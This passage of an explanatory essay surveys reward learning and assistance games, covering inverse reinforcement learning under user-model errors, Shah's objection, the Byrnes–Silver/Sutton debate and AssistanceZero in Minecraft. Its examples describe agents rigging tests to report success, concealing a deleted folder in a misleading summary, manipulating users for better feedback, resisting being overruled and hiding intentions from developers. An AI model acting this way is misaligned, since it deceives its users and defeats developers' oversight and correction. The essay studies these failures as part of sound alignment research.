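When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward together as the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Putting a minus sign in front of both takes very little extra code. So for any explanation of the programmer's behaviour, there is another, about as simple, in which she wants the exact opposite.

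The odd explanations above are also among the simplest. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. "She maximises a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does" adds only a few lines to the policy, as do "she minimises the negative of that reward" and "she acts from habit".

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than these. A realistic account would have to state the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An assistant that knows the policy has all these numbers, but it still has to judge which of them reflect error and which reflect taste. People from different cultures make that judgement differently,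 and the order of the questions can change how one person describes her own values. The results also depend on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, and no agreed definition of a "reasonable" language rules out such a design.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals from behaviour is hopeless. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and an assistant also needs some to infer a user's goals. A language model has probably absorbed many of them from human writing, but its developers can't check whether they are correct by observing people's behaviour, because that behaviour fits alternative assumptions equally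 well. Choosing a model of the user removes most of the ambiguity, but the accuracy of the inferred goal then depends on how accurate that model is.

### Small errors in the user model

Joar Skalse, who was finishing a doctorate at Oxford, made this dependence a central question of *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, the first post in a sequence that ended in February 2025. He asked how to measure the difference between two reward functions, how close they must be before it is safe to maximise one in place of the other, and which learning methods reliably get that close. He thought a mathematical theory of these questions was realistic within about one to three years if more people worked on it. He focused on IRL partly because it needs no human labels and so can use far more data than RLHF.

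He also proposed testing how errors in the user model affect the inferred reward. If the two errors are roughly proportional, IRL may be a workable way to learn what people want. If small errors in the user model can cause large errors in the reward, "we should probably give up on IRL". The test matters because nobody will ever have a perfect user model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Alessandro Abate, describes two ways researchers have tried to improve these models: adding detail by hand and learning the model from data. Both can reduce the error, but neither can be expected to remove it.

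That paper covered only whether the inferred reward was equivalent to the true one, so it could not distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) used a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5 they are close to unrelated, as almost all pairs of reward functions are. A small distance guarantees that maximising one reward does little harm by the standard of the other. Subtracting one reward function from the other would not give this guarantee, since a very weak preference for keeping the folder and a very weak preference for deleting it are numerically close despite being opposites.

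The user models studied include perfect optimality and the noisy rationality of the off-switch game. If people are noisily rational and the assistant's model of them is exactly right, the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly. The ranking is still correct if the model has the wrong noise level, because that error only multiplies the reward by a constant.

Errors about how much people discount the future are much more serious. Suppose the programmer's discount factor is 0.98 per step and the assistant's user model assumes 0.99. Take any reward R that fits her behaviour under this model, and form a second one:

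R′ = R + 0.99·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and Φ assigns a number to every state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the added terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only a constant that depends on the starting state. R and R′ therefore lead to the same behaviour, and the assistant can't tell them apart. At her real discount factor of 0.98, an extra 0.01·Φ(s′) remains at every step. If Φ is 1,000 in states where the experiments folder is gone and 0 elsewhere, R′ adds 10 for each step without the folder. If R only ranges from −1 to 1, that bonus outweighs R. This can happen even when the gap between the two discount factors is smaller, because a larger Φ can produce the same bonus.

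Skalse and Abate proved that this problem affects all the standard models. If the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the true one, the theory cannot guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the right one. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal, so the assumed factor will almost certainly be at least slightly wrong.

The same is true of errors about what people expect their actions to do. Suppose the programmer thinks a clean-up script works 90% of the time, but the assistant assumes she thinks it works 91% of the time. A reward of +9 when the script works and −91 when it fails averages zero at 91%, so the assistant can't detect whether it has been added. At 90%, the same reward averages −1. Multiplying both numbers by a thousand lowers that average to −1,000 but leaves the average at 91% at zero.

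Skalse and Abate also considered errors in the observed behaviour, such as those from seeing only a sample of someone's choices. If small changes in a person's reward produce only small changes in her behaviour, as they do under noisy rationality, very similar behaviour can come from nearly opposite rewards. Someone who keeps old folders 50.1% of the time looks much like someone who keeps them 49.9% of the time. This result is less alarming than the other two, because a person with such a faint preference loses little if the assistant infers the opposite. The error matters more if the assistant applies the inferred preference to thousands of repositories.

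By Skalse's own test, these results count against IRL as a way to find out what people want. Skalse and Abate call them a serious challenge and say that guaranteeing accurate inferences in real situations may be prohibitively difficult. But these are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. A learner biased towards small, simple rewards would never select one with a bonus of 1,000 for a missing folder. Skalse and Abate agree that excluding strange rewards in advance might rescue some guarantees, though the designers would need to be sure they had not also excluded the true reward. The theorems do not show how often an ordinary IRL system goes badly wrong, and they matter less for pure imitation.

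An assistant can also misjudge which options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues on this mistake, which in some cases has catastrophic effects. If the programmer leaves the folder alone because she lacks permission to delete it, an assistant that assumes she could have deleted it will conclude that she values it.

### A good fit and a bad outcome

The agenda also lists *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a paper Skalse contributed to. Its result, given in the subtitle, is that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Training error is how much the learned reward differs from the true reward on the data used to fit it. Regret is the gap between the true reward an agent gets and the most it could have got.

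A learned reward can have a low average error on its training data and still lead an agent to high regret. Suppose, as an invented example, that a learned reward correctly scores all but one kind of clean-up, the best of which is worth 9. The exception is a rare kind that deletes the tests along with the dead code. It is worth −20, but the learned reward gives it 10. If that kind makes up one in 10,000 training examples, the average error is only 30/10,000, or 0.003. An agent that maximises the learned reward will nevertheless choose the rare kind every time, for a regret of 29, because it looks for the highest score anywhere, while training error is averaged over the clean-ups that people happened to produce.

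Reward models trained on people's ratings, and judge models used as verifiers, can fail in the same way as IRL. The problem is therefore not a reason to prefer reward learning to the methods that outcome-trained agents already use. However, a revived programme would have to test each learned reward on held-out examples and also check what an agent does after training on it.

### Reading actions as signals

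*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows what an assistant loses by assuming, as plain IRL does, that a person acts as if nobody were watching her, and proposes a remedy. In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and each player has one block left. There are two possible shapes, here called wide and tall. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The pair scores 1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one.

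Let b be the robot's initial probability that the person wants the wide shape. If she does, a rational person working alone must put her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position will do, so the robot expects her to choose the side half the time. When she puts her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives the robot a new probability of

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

The paper calls this limit an inference ceiling, and she cannot raise it by acting more rationally. From b = 0.25, the robot reaches only 0.4. It still gives the tall shape the higher probability, so it completes that shape by putting its block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it by putting its own block at the side. She gets the tall shape either way, and the same happens from any starting probability below one third. A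 longer task might let her correct the robot, but in this one she has no further move.

Their method adds two layers of reasoning. The robot imagines a person who knows that a simple IRL robot is watching and chooses her block with its response in mind. It then interprets the real person's action as if she were that imagined person. Suppose b is 0.25 and the simple robot is somewhat noisy, choosing each response with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected score. After a block at the side, it adds its own at the side about 40% of the time. After a block on top, it adds another on top about 12% of the time. The imagined person's expected scores are then:

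| Her block | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Her best choice is now clearly the side if she wants the wide shape and the top if she wants the tall one. A robot that interprets her actions this way becomes certain of her goal after one block and completes the right shape, scoring the full 2. The simple robot's noise breaks the tie. If that robot always chose its best response, both of her options would score 0 under one goal and 2 under the other, and the robot could learn nothing about her goal from her action.

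Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal strategy for the whole game when the game is "action-separable", meaning that every goal has at least one action that signals it, no action signals two goals, and signalling doesn't reduce the person's reward. The proof also takes the limit in which both players are perfectly rational. The paperclip game in the original CIRL paper doesn't qualify, because the person had to give up 0.04 in reward to signal her goal. A game with more goals than actions doesn't qualify either. Many software tasks might come close to meeting the condition, because a user who can type has a huge number of possible signals, but only if she and the assistant agree on what each signal means.

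The method also makes a stronger assumption about the user than plain IRL does. If people in the block game build without trying to signal, someone who wants the tall shape will put her block at the side half the time, and the signal-reading robot will wrongly complete the wide shape. At b = 0.25, the pair would then score 1.25 on average, compared with 1.5 for a plain IRL robot. If everyone signals, the pair scores 2, and the plain IRL score is still 1.5. The new method therefore does better in this game only if more than a third of people signal. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge earlier concerns about this kind of sensitivity, but answer that their robot responds more to what people do even if its user model is wrong, so people have more control over the outcome. That is true for a user who learns how the robot interprets her, but a new user may not know that it reads her first move as a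 signal. Their tests use computed human choices in the same block game, so the results don't show how real people would behave.

Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026), in *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, describe a helper that sees only the other agent's actions and never any measure of success. They prove that over repeated interaction it reaches the best joint behaviour without inferring the objective, provided the objective is smooth and has no flat regions away from the best solution where the helper could get stuck. They tested the algorithm with human participants and with a reinforcement learning agent balancing a pole on a cart. The identifiability problem does not arise, because the helper doesn't have to choose between reward functions that explain the same behaviour. But it learns by repeatedly adjusting its actions, which suits steering and balancing better than deciding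 whether to delete a folder.

### The cost of computing an answer

Even with a correct user model, an assistant's best action is hard to compute. To solve an assistance game exactly, the assistant must plan over every belief it might come to hold about the goal, as well as over states of the world. Beliefs are probabilities, so there are infinitely many of them, and the number of possible futures grows with every step. The planning is also circular, because how the assistant should update its belief depends on the person's whole strategy, and the person's best strategy depends on what the assistant believes. A faster algorithm by Malik and colleagues removed one exponential factor from the computation, but Lazarski and Fisac still consider exact planning intractable for an assistant that must respond in real time. For action-separable games, their own procedure takes time proportional to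 the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions available to each player, which is about as much work as planning for a known goal.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give guarantees for a wider range of games, but in each round the human acts just once and the assistant responds once. With ten goals and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible pairs of strategies. They avoid searching through all these pairs by treating the assistant's strategy as a menu, with one response for each human action. The human picks whichever item suits her current goal. An extra item adds less value when the menu already has good ones, and efficient algorithms exist for problems with such diminishing returns.

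These algorithms approach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general, assuming that two classes of computational problems are different, as most experts believe. The total shortfall from the 63% target over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the players agree on a code beforehand, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

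The bound may take a very long time to become useful. If each player has five actions and the unstated constant in the formula is 1, it guarantees nothing until about two trillion rounds, or about 250 million with a shared code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary, and actual performance could be far better than the bound. The bound shows that learning is possible in principle without an exponential search, but it doesn't show that a user would see the benefit.

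The assumptions limit the result further. Both players have a finite list of actions. The human's goal can change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does, because the whole sequence is fixed before play starts. She also has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which calculates a joint plan from her past goals and changes it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. A simulated user in training could do this, but a programmer at work would not. The assistant also sees the true reward after every round, so it does not have to infer the goal from her behaviour alone. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with one fixed goal for future work, although this is the usual situation when a programmer asks an agent to clean up a repository.

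## Theory: whether the results carry over to trained networks

The proofs about deference and inference describe an agent designed to hold beliefs about a person's goal and act on them. Language model developers instead choose the data, the reward and the update rule, and training produces a network whose inner workings they did not write. Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks this difference is a good reason not to work on assistance games.

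### Shah's objection

Shah worked on the older research himself, and Filan (2020) interviewed him about his attempt to learn people's biases and goals at the same time. He made the objection in online comments from about 2022, starting from how an AI system gets its abilities. If programmers write an explicit planning or search algorithm, they can also write the part that holds a probability distribution over goals. Shah said he would be excited to push assistance games forward if advanced AI seemed likely to be built this way.

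Deep learning searches through a vast number of possible programs, one for each setting of the network's weights, for a program that performs well on the training objective. The intelligence is in the program that the search finds, not in the search. For assistance-style safety, that program would have to track what people might want and narrow the possibilities by observing people. But training constrains only the program's behavior on the training inputs. Many programs behave identically on those inputs, and only some reason about uncertain goals.

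Suppose that in the training repositories, any folder unchanged for six months is rubbish, while newer folders are sometimes needed. One program decides whether to ask about a folder by estimating how likely it is to be needed and how bad it would be to lose it. Another asks about every folder changed in the last six months and deletes the rest. During training, both ask the same questions, delete the same folders and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either. Then a user asks for a clean-up of a repository where a folder unchanged for three years holds the only copy of her experimental data. The first program asks her about the folder, and the second deletes it.

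Shah added that anyone who tries to close this gap ends up rediscovering problems that other alignment researchers already work on. He also doubted that good methods for handling explicit probabilities over large spaces of reward functions would arrive in time. But he did not think the theory was wrong. He thought it describes what people should want from an assistant, but not how to build one. He was not even worried about an agent that eventually stops deferring, provided its space of possible goals and its user model are right.

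He does not appear to have withdrawn the objection. In notes posted in *rohinmshah's Shortform* after Google released Gemini 3, he says that Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against misalignment could extend to superintelligence. The first aims to produce an aligned model, partly through "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge AI work. The second uses monitoring and access control to limit the harm a misaligned model could do. Neither requires the agent to have beliefs about its user's goal.

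Shah's objection applies equally to the alternatives. A developer who repairs a verifier and rewards honest work also constrains behaviour only on the training inputs, and the network may have learned to be honest only where someone checks. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer better verifiers to training with hidden goals. The theorems can't settle the choice either, so experiments on whether trained assistants respond to corrections are more relevant.

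### What outcome training produces

The older theory assumes an agent that plans towards a goal and is unsure what the goal is. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might produce the planning, even if it doesn't produce the uncertainty. Or it might only make a model more reliable at things it could already do.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies reinforcement learning agents and the brain, argues for the more modest effect in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. A model that imitates text can learn something from every token (a word or piece of a word), while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to learn anything new. The agent in the earlier example passed two of its eight clean-up attempts. At that rate, learning whether an attempt passed gives about 0.8 bits of information, slightly less than the result of a coin toss,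 even if the attempt was 50,000 tokens long. On this account, the model gets its methods of reasoning from human text, and reinforcement learning mostly makes it better at choosing when to use each one.

A small amount of information can still have a large effect on behaviour. Byrnes himself gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. If its designers swap the rewards for winning and losing, the same code learns to lose with superhuman skill. Reinforcement learning also makes up a growing share of training. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* cites Yann LeCun's comparison of machine learning to a cake, with reinforcement learning as the cherry on top, and adds that it may now account for a larger share of the computing used to train agents.

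*RL in Name Only?* argues that researchers usually treat the state of the world as only the text so far, which makes the decision problem so simple that it hardly needs reinforcement learning. This criticism fits a model answering a maths question better than an agent. When an agent runs a command, it receives output that it did not write and may not have expected, and the command can have lasting effects, such as deleting a folder.

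There is some evidence that training a model on a narrow outcome also changes its behaviour on other tasks. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The model learned to betray an opponent that cooperated, and afterwards it was also more selfish on unrelated tests, such as dividing a sum with someone who has no say. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models learned to exploit loopholes in their training environments, and the exploits carried over to new tasks.

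In both results, habits spread beyond the task on which the model learned them, but neither result shows planning. The model in the Prisoner's Dilemma study may have acquired the goal of benefiting itself, or it may just have moved towards imitating more selfish people. Participants in a discussion on Shah's page disagreed about how far current models plan ahead. One pointed out that a human programmer asked to add a feature will also think about promotion and the next job, whereas a language model's written reasoning is almost entirely about the task. Another expected coding agents to need to plan further ahead soon, because doing well on a large project requires thinking about whoever works on the code next.

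Even if long tasks produce planners, ordinary outcome training gives them little reason to doubt their goals. The prompt is fixed and usually nobody is there to answer questions, so asking one uses up a step and earns no reward. The likely result is a capable planner that is confident about its goals. In the off-switch game, such an agent has the least reason to let anyone overrule it.

### A wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal

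An outcome-trained agent can end up pursuing something its developers did not want because they rewarded the wrong thing (outer misalignment) or because the network learned a different goal from the one they rewarded (inner misalignment). Developers can often tell which happened by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. A high score means the reward was wrong, and a low score means the network learned a different goal.

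Suppose a developer rewards an agent that cleans up code repositories whenever the tests pass, and the agent replaces each test with a line that always reports success. It gets a perfect score because the reward is wrong. The agent can also fail when the reward is correct. Suppose the owner of each training repository inspects the result and scores it fairly, but in all of those repositories, folders with "old" in the name happened to be worthless. The network learns to delete anything labelled "old", and later deletes a folder called "old_but_needed". The owner would give that a terrible score, but training has ended and nobody scores the deletion before the folder is gone.

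In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes explains the second failure using an agent that evaluates its plans with a learned value function, which estimates how much reward a situation will bring. The estimate comes to match the true reward in familiar situations but may be far off for a new kind of plan. His clearest example is that many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although the brain's reward system would respond strongly if they took it. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the reward. Whoever designed the reward would see an agent that behaved this way as out of control. A language model trained with the simple update rule described earlier has no separate value function, so a wrongly learned goal would have to be in the policy itself, where it is harder to find.

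The older theory addresses the problem of giving an agent the wrong reward. It doesn't address whether the agent learns some other goal, because the robot in an assistance game maximises the shared reward by definition. Shah's objection is largely that a trained network might learn another goal. Skalse's programme has the same gap, as he concedes in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, though it may suggest what to look for inside a network. He adds that inner alignment, or getting the network to learn the intended goal, may be a bigger problem than specifying the right reward, but he thinks this is unclear.

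The boundary is less clear in practice. IBM Research describes exploits that can arise even when the reward function is correctly designed, because the environment contains hidden correlations or "shortcut" signals. If a shortcut earns a high score without the intended work, developers can treat it as a faulty reward and harden the environment. If the shortcut and the intended work always coincide in training, no score looks suspicious, and the fault appears only after deployment, when the two no longer coincide. Training with hidden goals has the same weakness, because a network could learn to satisfy the simulated user, with all its quirks, instead of the person that user represents.

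### The case for more work on rewards

Skalse used the example of chess to argue that only reward optimisation can take an AI system beyond what people already know how to do. When he wrote this in early 2025, he thought reinforcement learning was not essential to language models, since developers could get similar results from example answers or careful prompts. He expected it to become important once they wanted models to go beyond human methods. Developers have since made it central to training, which fits his prediction.

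But a reward can come from a verifier instead of being learned. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), the mathematics program AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a verifier that checks proofs. AlphaProof supports Skalse's claim that optimising a reward can take a system past its human examples, but it also shows that a good verifier can be enough without a learned reward. The argument for learning rewards from people is strongest where no such verifier exists.

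In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. To illustrate the difficulty of choosing a reward, he notes that a reward function can penalise only the lies it detects, so a penalty for lying is identical to a penalty for getting caught lying. He wants researchers to study how the human brain's reward system at least sometimes produces compassion and respect for norms, and to look for a reward that would make an AI system care about people for their own sake.

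Byrnes's argument only partly supports reviving the older work, because it is about agents that learn mainly by reinforcement and search, as the game-playing systems of the 2010s did. He expects AI to return to such agents. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* explicitly excludes today's language models from its argument, on the grounds that they mostly choose actions by imitating human text. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) adds that language models have no equivalent of the open-ended learning that people do over long periods.

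This exclusion becomes harder to defend as developers rely more on outcome training. Byrnes argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that reinforcement learning tends to create models that systematically get high scores by any available means. In his reply to Silver and Sutton, he had already noticed a small but increasing amount of ruthless behaviour in language models trained this way. A commenter on his call for a new field thought the field should cover language models now. On that view, pretraining supplies many possible behaviours and reinforcement learning selects among them, yet most alignment research studies the few rewards already in use and seldom tries others.

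Byrnes is also pessimistic about learned rewards. He expects that an agent that searches hard will exploit their errors, like the earlier agent that always chose the clean-up that deleted the tests. He imagines paying a clever person for years to get the highest possible marks from a language model judge, and predicts that she would become an expert at tricking it. His view is therefore a reason to fund research on rewards, but not a return to reward learning as it stood in 2020.

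### Adapting the reward from user feedback

Silver and Sutton offer a more optimistic plan. They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, because an agent trained on such ratings can't discover strategies the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer signals from the world, such as exam results, costs or error rates. No single signal captures what a user wants, so a neural network would combine several to suit her goal. If she asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. She would also report how satisfied she is. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, in which the agent maximises the current reward and the network adjusts that reward to maximise user feedback. They believe a small amount of human data could then guide a great deal of autonomous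 learning.

They say this would make AI safer because people could correct a bad reward gradually. In their example, people would become concerned about an agent told to make paperclips long before it used up the Earth's resources, and the reward would change in response. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set one another, and accept that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. In an April 2026 interview with *WIRED*, Silver later repeated his broader view that AI must learn from its own experience, according to rustj in *The Shape of the Ask*.

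Silver and Sutton's plan is a form of reward learning, but it is not an assistance game. In an assistance game, the user's complaint is evidence about a goal the agent already has, so hearing it helps the agent pursue that goal. In the main version of Silver and Sutton's plan, the agent maximises its current reward, which a separate process may later replace. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to prevent the complaint. In a footnote, they say that user feedback could instead be seen as the agent's single overall reward. Byrnes replies that the agent could then increase its reward by pressuring or manipulating the user into giving better feedback.

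He reads the plan, with some uncertainty, as a system that sets the weights on perhaps a hundred measurements. His main reply is that adjusting the weights does not help if every possible setting leads to dangerous behaviour. For example, an agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach her tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for her sleep could drug her.

An invented example shows what this reply depends on. Suppose a clean-up agent can do honest work, or it can delete a needed folder and write a summary that hides the fact. Each signal runs from 0 to 1:

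| Signal | Honest clean-up | Concealed deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clutter removed | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| User's rating | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Independent comparison of files before and after | 0.9 | 0.2 |

If the reward uses only the first three signals, no set of positive weights makes honest work the better choice, because concealment does at least as well on each of them. The user's feedback can't correct the reward either, because the concealment has fooled her. Adding the fourth signal, the file comparison, makes honest work score higher if its weight is above about 0.57 and the other weights are all 1. So Byrnes is right if a capable agent can find an exploit that beats honest work for every available signal, but Silver and Sutton's plan can work if some signals keep exposing the exploits. Byrnes gives examples but no proof, and Silver and Sutton do not identify signals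 that would keep exposing exploits. Finding such signals is much the same task as building better verifiers.

The two sides are closer on current systems than the argument suggests. Byrnes agrees that developers can train an agent, see what goes wrong, change the reward and try again, and he expects this to work for some time. In the discussion below his reply, he predicted that AI companies would soon fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model without new ideas. He thinks this approach will stop working once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as another obstacle and hides its intentions until the developers can no longer stop it.

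### Observations that would decide between them

Shah's objection leads to a practical test of whether a trained assistant tracks uncertain goals or follows a rule that happened to fit its training. An experimenter could keep the request and the folder the same, and change only how much an answer is worth. In the earlier example, the agent was 90% sure that a folder was rubbish, deleting rubbish was worth 1, and deleting needed work was worth −20. Suppose that asking a question costs 0.3. The experimenter then varies the loss by telling the agent how complete the backup is:

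| Value of deleting needed work | Expected gain from asking, before its cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (no backup) | 0.9 | Ask |
| −5 (partial backup) | 0.5 | Ask |
| −1 (nearly complete backup) | 0.1 | Delete |

An agent that weighs uncertain goals should stop asking in the last case. One that has learned to ask before deleting any folder will ask in all three, and one that has learned to finish quickly will never ask. Researchers would need to test the agents on kinds of task absent from training, such as revoking passwords or cancelling orders, and repeat the tests after further training on outcomes. If agents trained with hidden goals adjusted their questions correctly across many such tasks, Shah's objection would matter much less in practice. If their questions depended instead on the wording of the request or the type of file, he would be right that training had found the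 wrong program. No set of tests can cover every input, so a pass would be weaker evidence than a failure.

Testing Byrnes's disagreement with Silver and Sutton would require a series of increasingly capable agents, each with a reward that adapts to user feedback. Independent reviewers with full access to the agents' actions would measure how much of the high-scoring behaviour was still bad after the reward had adapted. A low share that fell as capability grew would support Silver and Sutton, at least for the abilities tested, while a rising share would support Byrnes. The strongest evidence for Byrnes would be agents that earned their scores by influencing what users saw or said. Finding no such behaviour would not refute him, because he expects problems only from agents that plan well enough to hide them.

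## Experiments: training assistants that are not told the goal

Shah objected that deep learning might not produce an assistant that reasons about uncertain goals, even if the theory of such assistants is sound. Laidlaw and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt in the assistance-game tradition to train such an assistant, using a building game set in Minecraft. Other researchers have trained small language models to help simulated users whose goals the models can't see, usually without calling this an assistance game.

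### Building a house without the blueprint

In the Minecraft game, a human and an assistant build a house together in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the human sees a transparent blueprint of the house. Both can move, place blocks and break them. A correct placement or removal adds one point to the pair's score, and an incorrect one subtracts a point. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistants only on houses that had not appeared in training. An assistant can dig a foundation knowing very little about the house, but it needs much more specific information to add decorations.

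They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used relative of the REINFORCE rule. PPO makes an action more likely if more reward than expected follows it, and it doesn't try to predict what the human will do next. It easily learned to build houses from a visible blueprint. With the blueprint hidden, it barely helped a simulated human who imitated real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
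|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory of earlier steps | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a wider set of trials, some PPO assistants did more harm than good. The worst had a net contribution of −14.4% of the house.

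Laidlaw and colleagues argue that noise in the reward leads an assistant trained with PPO to build little or nothing. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that a wall continues into the next space. Placing a block there is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, but any single attempt earns either +1 or −1. PPO evaluates the attempt using the total reward over the following steps, which also includes reward from the human's correct and incorrect actions. This variation makes the small average benefit hard to detect. Early in training, when the assistant's guesses are poor, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks loses points, so the assistant learns to do little of either.

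Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduced the noise. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn in a footnote that training this way no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting so that it can take the actions itself. A coding agent rewarded only for its own useful edits would have a similar reason to lock the programmer out of a file. Rewarding it for the final state of the repository, whoever produced it, would not create this incentive.

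### Planning with guesses about the goal

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with tree search, a method that simulates possible moves and explores the promising ones further. AlphaZero can simulate a board game exactly because it knows the rules and the winning conditions. An assistant knows neither the human's next action nor the house she wants, so the AssistanceZero network has to predict both. The network has four outputs, called heads:

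- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates the reward still to come.
- The goal head gives the probability of each block type at each location.
- The human-action head predicts what the human will do next.

At each step of a simulation, the search picks an action for the assistant, draws a human action from the network's predictions and works out where the blocks end up. It then estimates the reward by averaging over possible goals:

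R̂ = Σ p̂(θ) · R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here p̂(θ) is the predicted probability of goal θ, given everything that has happened so far. For the wall block, the search calculates the average of 0.2 directly, while PPO has to estimate it from many rewards of +1 and −1. The sum covers more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, but the game scores each block separately, so the search needs only the probabilities for that block's location. This approximation avoids exact planning, which is intractable.

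Laidlaw and colleagues ran 100 search simulations for each action during training. The policy head learned to imitate the actions the search favoured. The goal head learned from the true blueprint, which the assistant never received as an input. After training, the assistant did just as well without search, building 27.3% of the house, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during use.

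When Laidlaw and colleagues added a goal-prediction task to their best PPO assistant, its share of the building fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. Predicting the goal seems to help only if training also uses the prediction to choose actions.

The Minecraft result matters for language models because developers mostly train them with PPO or related methods such as GRPO, which uses the average reward of a group of attempts as its baseline. If the result carried over, adding hidden goals to an ordinary training run might produce assistants that avoid committing to anything. But a language model starts reinforcement learning with a good idea of what people usually mean, whereas the PPO assistant had to learn both to predict houses and to act on its predictions from the same noisy reward. Conversations are also much shorter than the Minecraft episodes, which last up to 1,500 steps. In the experiments below,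 PPO and GRPO both produced better assistants in short conversations. Those experiments don't cover agents that run hundreds of commands while the user occasionally steps in, which are closer to the Minecraft case.

### From simulated builders to real ones

To choose a simulated human for training, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 episodes and compared eight simulated builders with them. Two planned almost optimally and finished nearly the whole house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. The best pure imitator predicted people's moves well, but its small errors accumulated, and it finished only 41% in that time. A builder that combined imitation with planning reached 75%, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant. Assistants trained with the near-optimal builders performed worst across the whole set of simulated builders. This fits the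 theoretical warnings about wrong user models, although here the wrong models made the assistants less useful but did not reverse their goals.

Sixteen new participants then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human player, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. Several were impressed that after a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero went on to break others like them. The theory predicts this behaviour in an assistant that treats a correction as evidence about the goal.

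The study doesn't show that assistance games are better than the usual way of training language models. The imitation-trained assistant stood in for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues left out RLHF because it usually compares single responses, and people would struggle to judge whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. The imitator also saw only nine episodes of an expert assisting someone, although it had first learned to predict builders' moves from 10,000 simulated episodes. AssistanceZero practised at length with a simulated partner and an exact score. Some of its advantage may therefore come from practice with a reward, which outcome-trained agents already get.

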